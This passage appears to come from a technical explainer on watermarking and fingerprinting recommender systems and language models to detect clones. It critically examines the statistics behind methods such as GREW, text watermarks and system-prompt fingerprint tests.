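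Cloning with Yue and colleagues' method weakened the mark, especially in longer sequences. With five items, the right continuation was in the clone's top ten every time on three data sets and 75% of the time on beauty products. With 20 items, starting from the least popular one, it was there every time on the larger film data set, 11% of the time on the smaller one and never on beauty products.

Short sequences survive better but are weaker evidence. A two-item sequence gives the owner only one prediction to check, and an independent recommender could have learned the same pairing from a few customers with unusual tastes. The choice of items matters too. When Zhang and colleagues took each next item from the recommender's 100 highest scores instead of its 100 lowest, the unmarked recommender had 34% of the continuations in its top 100. It had none with the lowest scores, but that was almost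 guaranteed because the owner chose items that the same model had ranked last, so the result is little evidence about a rival's model.

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in language models that had memorised answers to odd questions to make them identifiable. The models often stopped giving those answers after someone changed the system prompt or fine-tuned them. The researchers instead added a statistical mark to all answers in one domain, such as French text, and could still detect it after such changes with 1,000 queries. They tested redeployed copies of the original model's weights, not clones trained on its answers. Such a clone could learn the mark only if the cloner had asked questions in that domain.

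### Green and red items

*Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also replaces memorised patterns with a statistical mark. Its method, GREW, uses a secret key to label some items green and the rest red, then moves green items slightly higher in the recommendation lists. Any one list looks ordinary, but the owner can work out the colours with the key and count the green items over thousands of lists.

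The colours come from the following calculation:

1. Each item has a vector e_i of d learned numbers, and similar items have similar vectors. The key determines a random direction v, and the program computes c_i = (e_i · v)/√d. Similar films therefore get similar values.
2. For each request, the program combines the key with the user's history to get a number ŝ between 0 and 1.
3. Item i is green for that request if |sin(ω(c_i + ŝ))| ≤ γ, where ω controls how finely the colours alternate.

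Similar films usually share a colour, and the colours change from one history to another, so the mark doesn't always favour the same films. The paper gives γ, which it treats as the green share, as 0.33 in one place and 0.5 in another. The 0.5 is probably the threshold on the sine, which makes a third of the items green at the published setting of ω = 2π, because |sin| is below 0.5 for a third of its cycle.

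The recommender then adds a bonus to the score of each green item among its 50 or 100 highest-scoring items. The bonus is close to zero when a few items score far above the rest and larger when several score about the same. During training, the program also adjusts the bonus until the share of green items reaches a target.

Suppose the recommender scores *Aliens* at 3.0, *Predator* at 2.4, *Total Recall* at 2.3 and *Notting Hill* at 0.5, and the last two are green. A bonus of 0.2 raises *Total Recall* to 2.5, above *Predator*. *Notting Hill* scores too low to get a bonus.

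The table shows HR@10, in per cent, for three ID-based originals on films.

| Original | Unmarked | GREW | AOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 20.30 | 20.25 | 19.62 |
| SASRec | 27.23 | 27.19 | 27.18 |
| NARM | 27.56 | 26.29 | 23.15 |

On Steam games and beauty products, GREW never lowered HR@10 by more than 0.2 points, but the loss depends on the settings. Limiting the bonus to the top 30 items cut BERT4Rec's HR@10 on films to 9.7%.

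### Counting green items

If a share p of items should be green by chance and the owner finds G green items among N, the test statistic is

z = (G − pN) / √(N × p × (1 − p))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the count of green items and its expected value. Suppose the key makes half the catalogue green, and 560 of 1,000 recommended items are green when 500 are expected. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8, so z = 60/15.8, or about 3.8. An independent recommender would reach that score about once in 14,000 tests. The result still falls just short of GREW's threshold of z > 4, which requires at least 564 green items. The same 56% share among 2,000 items would give a z of 5.4.

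The formula assumes that each item is a separate random draw, but GREW gives similar items the same colour, and a recommendation list is full of similar items. In the extreme case, the 1,000 items come from 100 lists of ten, and every list is all green or all red. The owner then has only 100 observations, of which 56 are green, so z = (56 − 50)/5 = 1.2. An independent recommender would score at least that high about 12% of the time. Real lists fall somewhere between this case and separate random draws.

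The published counts suggest that an unmarked model can exceed the detection threshold. Among 120,800 film recommendations from the unmarked SASRec model, 33.9% were green. If the expected share is 33%, the model's z-score is 6.9. If it is exactly one third, the z-score is 4.4, still above the threshold. Zhou, Gao and colleagues report z-scores of 114 for the marked BERT4Rec and 182 for the marked SASRec, but they measured each against the unmarked version of the same model, which an owner testing a rival's recommender does not have.

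After cloning, the z-scores fell to 5.1 for BERT4Rec and 6.5 for SASRec. The team counts both as proof of ownership because they are above 4. If these tests also covered 120,800 items, a z of 6.5 means the green share was less than one percentage point above the expected value. The unmarked SASRec and BERT4Rec models differed by four points. To show that the mark survives cloning, the team would need to run the same test on several independently trained recommenders and get clearly lower scores.

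The paper's "verification" scores for GREW and AOW measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. After cloning, GREW's score for BERT4Rec on films is 95.9% and AOW's is 26.1%. GREW's score is 1 minus the p-value, so 95.9% means p = 0.041, a result that about one in 24 independent recommenders would reach. AOW's score is the share of continuations that the clone ranked first, which is about one in four. A recommender that ordered the 3,416 films at random would rank at least one of four correct continuations first only about once in 850 tries. GREW's score rose to 100.00% when the test counted the clone's top 20 items instead of only the first.

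The mark also made cloning slightly less faithful. Agreement@10 fell from 0.498 to 0.419 for BERT4Rec and from 0.424 to 0.326 for SASRec.

No published study has tested either watermark on a language-model recommender. Both GREW and GRO need the model's score for every item, so an operator who only prompts a hosted model would have to reorder the finished list instead.

### Marks in text

The text a language-model recommender writes can also carry a watermark. One common kind uses a secret key and the previous few tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. Another kind leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces the random draw with a choice determined by the key. If the next word is "film" with probability 0.6 and "movie" with probability 0.4, the key determines which one appears.

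*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in it, whereas fine-tuning on unmarked text is hard to detect in realistic conditions. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting this trace with p-values below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

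*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains the usual test. The owner feeds marked text to the suspect model, records its most likely next token at each step, and counts the green ones. A model that never trained on marked text should choose green tokens at the expected rate. Repeated phrases can produce a false signal, because the model may copy a green token from earlier in the same text.

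*TextSeal* (2026) applied this test to a 3-billion-parameter clone trained on about 2,000 worked mathematics solutions from a 14-billion-parameter original. All three kinds of mark passed into the clone, and the paper's own mark gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. But the test scored 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens and needed the clone's prediction at every step, which a service that shows only titles doesn't reveal. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) needs only the suspected model's finished answers. Its test gave p-values below 0.05 for all four models when marked text made up 3.3% of the training tokens, but one in 20 models not trained on marked text would also score below 0.05.

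Marks are harder to find in single short answers. Dang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection*, trained a clone on marked news summaries and tested whether the clone's summaries carried the mark. Their method, SAFESEAL, replaces ordinary words with synonyms chosen by the key, and its detector flagged 72.8% of the clone's summaries. The rate was 5.4% for a competing synonym method and close to zero for marks added during generation. The marks in the *TextSeal* experiment were also added during generation, so the results probably differ because of the amount of text in each test. SAFESEAL's detector also wrongly flagged about 7% of unmarked text from one other model.

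Dang, Lai and colleagues (2025) reviewed text watermarks in *SoK* and concluded that the marks were not ready for deployment, mainly because they made the text worse. Across four open models, perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model) rose by an average of 21% with the gentlest of seven marks and about elevenfold with the harshest. Some marks changed facts, for example by turning a 0.7% fall in share prices into a 0.6% fall.

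Newer watermarks have weakened the objection about quality. *TextSeal*'s watermark left average accuracy on 12 benchmarks unchanged at a typical setting, and people who compared 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers had no preference 79% of the time. Removal is still a problem. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a clone can learn the original's abilities without keeping its watermark, so a recommender that tests negative may still be a clone.

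### Why titles leave little room

A text watermark works by choosing between words that would do equally well, but the words of a film title are fixed. SAFESEAL leaves names unchanged to keep the text accurate, and a list of titles consists entirely of names.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) explains that fine-tuning changes a model most where several next words are about equally likely, so a watermark's trace is concentrated there. When a data set has very short answers, the method instead prompts the suspect model to continue longer marked passages from it. The owner of a recommender that returns only titles has few such passages.

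The recommender can vary only which titles it names, so a list of ten gives about ten choices. Suppose half the titles are green and a clone names green ones 55% of the time. Reaching z = 4 then takes 1,600 independent choices, or 160 lists. If the clone has kept only a weak trace and names green titles 51% of the time, it takes 40,000 choices, or 4,000 lists.

A mark that favours some titles, as GREW does, changes the recommendations. A mark that replaces the random draw with a key would avoid this, because the key could decide whether each viewer sees *Aliens* or *Predator* first without changing how often each film comes first overall. But *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models need many examples to learn marks that barely distort the text. Explanations such as "Because you watched *Alien*" give more room for a mark, but a clone trained only on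 the titles would not learn it.

### Traces of a copied system prompt

A rival might copy the operator's hidden prompt and run it on its own model. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested whether the operator could detect this from the answers alone. For each of eight public benchmarks, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to serve as the copy, and an unrelated prompt for a different task in the same field. They ran the prompts on four commercial models and collected 288,000 answers.

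The test converts answers into vectors that represent their meaning. For each question, it separately averages the vectors of three answers from the original and three from the suspect, then measures how similar the two averages are. Because any two answers to a factual question resemble each other, it subtracts the similarity between the original's answers and those given under the unrelated prompt. A positive result suggests that the suspect uses a copied prompt.

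The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model (0.5 is chance). It was 0.725 when they ran on different models, ranging from 0.665 when the suspect's model was Qwen to 0.845 when it was Claude. When the models differed, choosing the questions on which the original and unrelated prompts gave the most different answers raised the AUC by 0.120. For a film service, such questions might be viewing histories for which one of the operator's own rules changes the recommended list.

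Most of the detection failures that matter for recommenders involved short answers. In a task where the model labelled a review as positive or negative, prompts registered on Claude and copied to GPT or DeepSeek gave AUCs of 0.239 and 0.264, worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that answers need to be longer than about 50 tokens for reliable detection across model families, but a list of ten four-token titles has only 40. Even on the same model, adding one sentence asking for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short, fixed answers, though it hardly affected the AUC on general-knowledge questions. An honest operator could add such a sentence for ordinary reasons.

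The proposed decision rule is also too loose to support an accusation. The rule is to send the suspect 25 questions and declare it a copy if more than half give a positive result. If an innocent suspect's results are equally likely to be positive or negative, it has a 50% chance of being accused. Requiring at least 19 positive results would reduce that chance to 0.7%. Real copies gave positive results 78.6% of the time on average in the study, so the stricter rule would identify 72% of them, assuming the questions are independent.

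Another problem is that the unrelated prompts were written for different tasks. A rival film service would have its own prompt asking for film recommendations, and its answers would probably resemble the original's more than answers to a different task do. The test could therefore flag an independent competitor as a clone. Kusano and colleagues found that simple recommendation prompts work well, which makes this more likely because two operators could easily write similar ones.

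The study covers copied prompts, not models trained on the original's answers. A clone built by fine-tuning may have no system prompt, because its weights already reproduce the original prompt's effects. It might still be identified as a copy if it imitates the original closely enough, but this is untested.

### What a positive test shows

If a watermark test is sound, a positive result shows that marked answers probably influenced the suspect's training, but not who collected them. The suspect's developer might have bought a data set containing them or gathered them from public pages without knowing their source. A positive result also doesn't show that the suspect is a faithful copy, because a watermark can be detectable when only 5% of the training text is marked, and the other 95% could come from elsewhere.

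The mark may also be forged. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* points out that someone who trains a model to produce another company's watermark could use that model to make damaging text look as if it came from that company. The 2025 review notes that such attacks work only on some marks and usually take many queries.

An owner can also make a false claim. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) warns that verification with a secret key can be biased towards the owner. Suppose a dishonest owner collects 1,000 recommendations from an innocent rival and tries one key after another. After about 14,000 keys, the owner can expect to find one that gives a z of 3.8 or more. A false claim is even easier with memorised sequences, because the owner can ask the rival for a recommendation, add it to the history, ask again, and present the resulting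 sequence as a watermark.

Registering the key or the sequence with a neutral party before anyone collects evidence would prevent both tricks. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) goes further by having a trusted auditor run the test without the key. The auditor gets marked and unmarked text from the owner's service and judges which the disputed text resembles more. The test still relies on the owner to supply honest samples.

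Even a sound result is not a legal finding. Chen and colleagues describe their result as statistical evidence and recommend using the test only when there is already reason for suspicion. *PURA* (2026), a paper on watermarks for AI-generated text, warns against punishing anyone based on watermark detection alone. Gloaguen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no precedent had established whether model owners' licences are enforceable.

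Query logs can provide independent evidence by showing which accounts collected large numbers of lists. Watermarking each account's lists with a separate key could connect those logs to the clone. In a test with up to five users, SAFESEAL's detector identified whose key had marked a text with about 92% accuracy, but the texts came from the original model, not from a clone.
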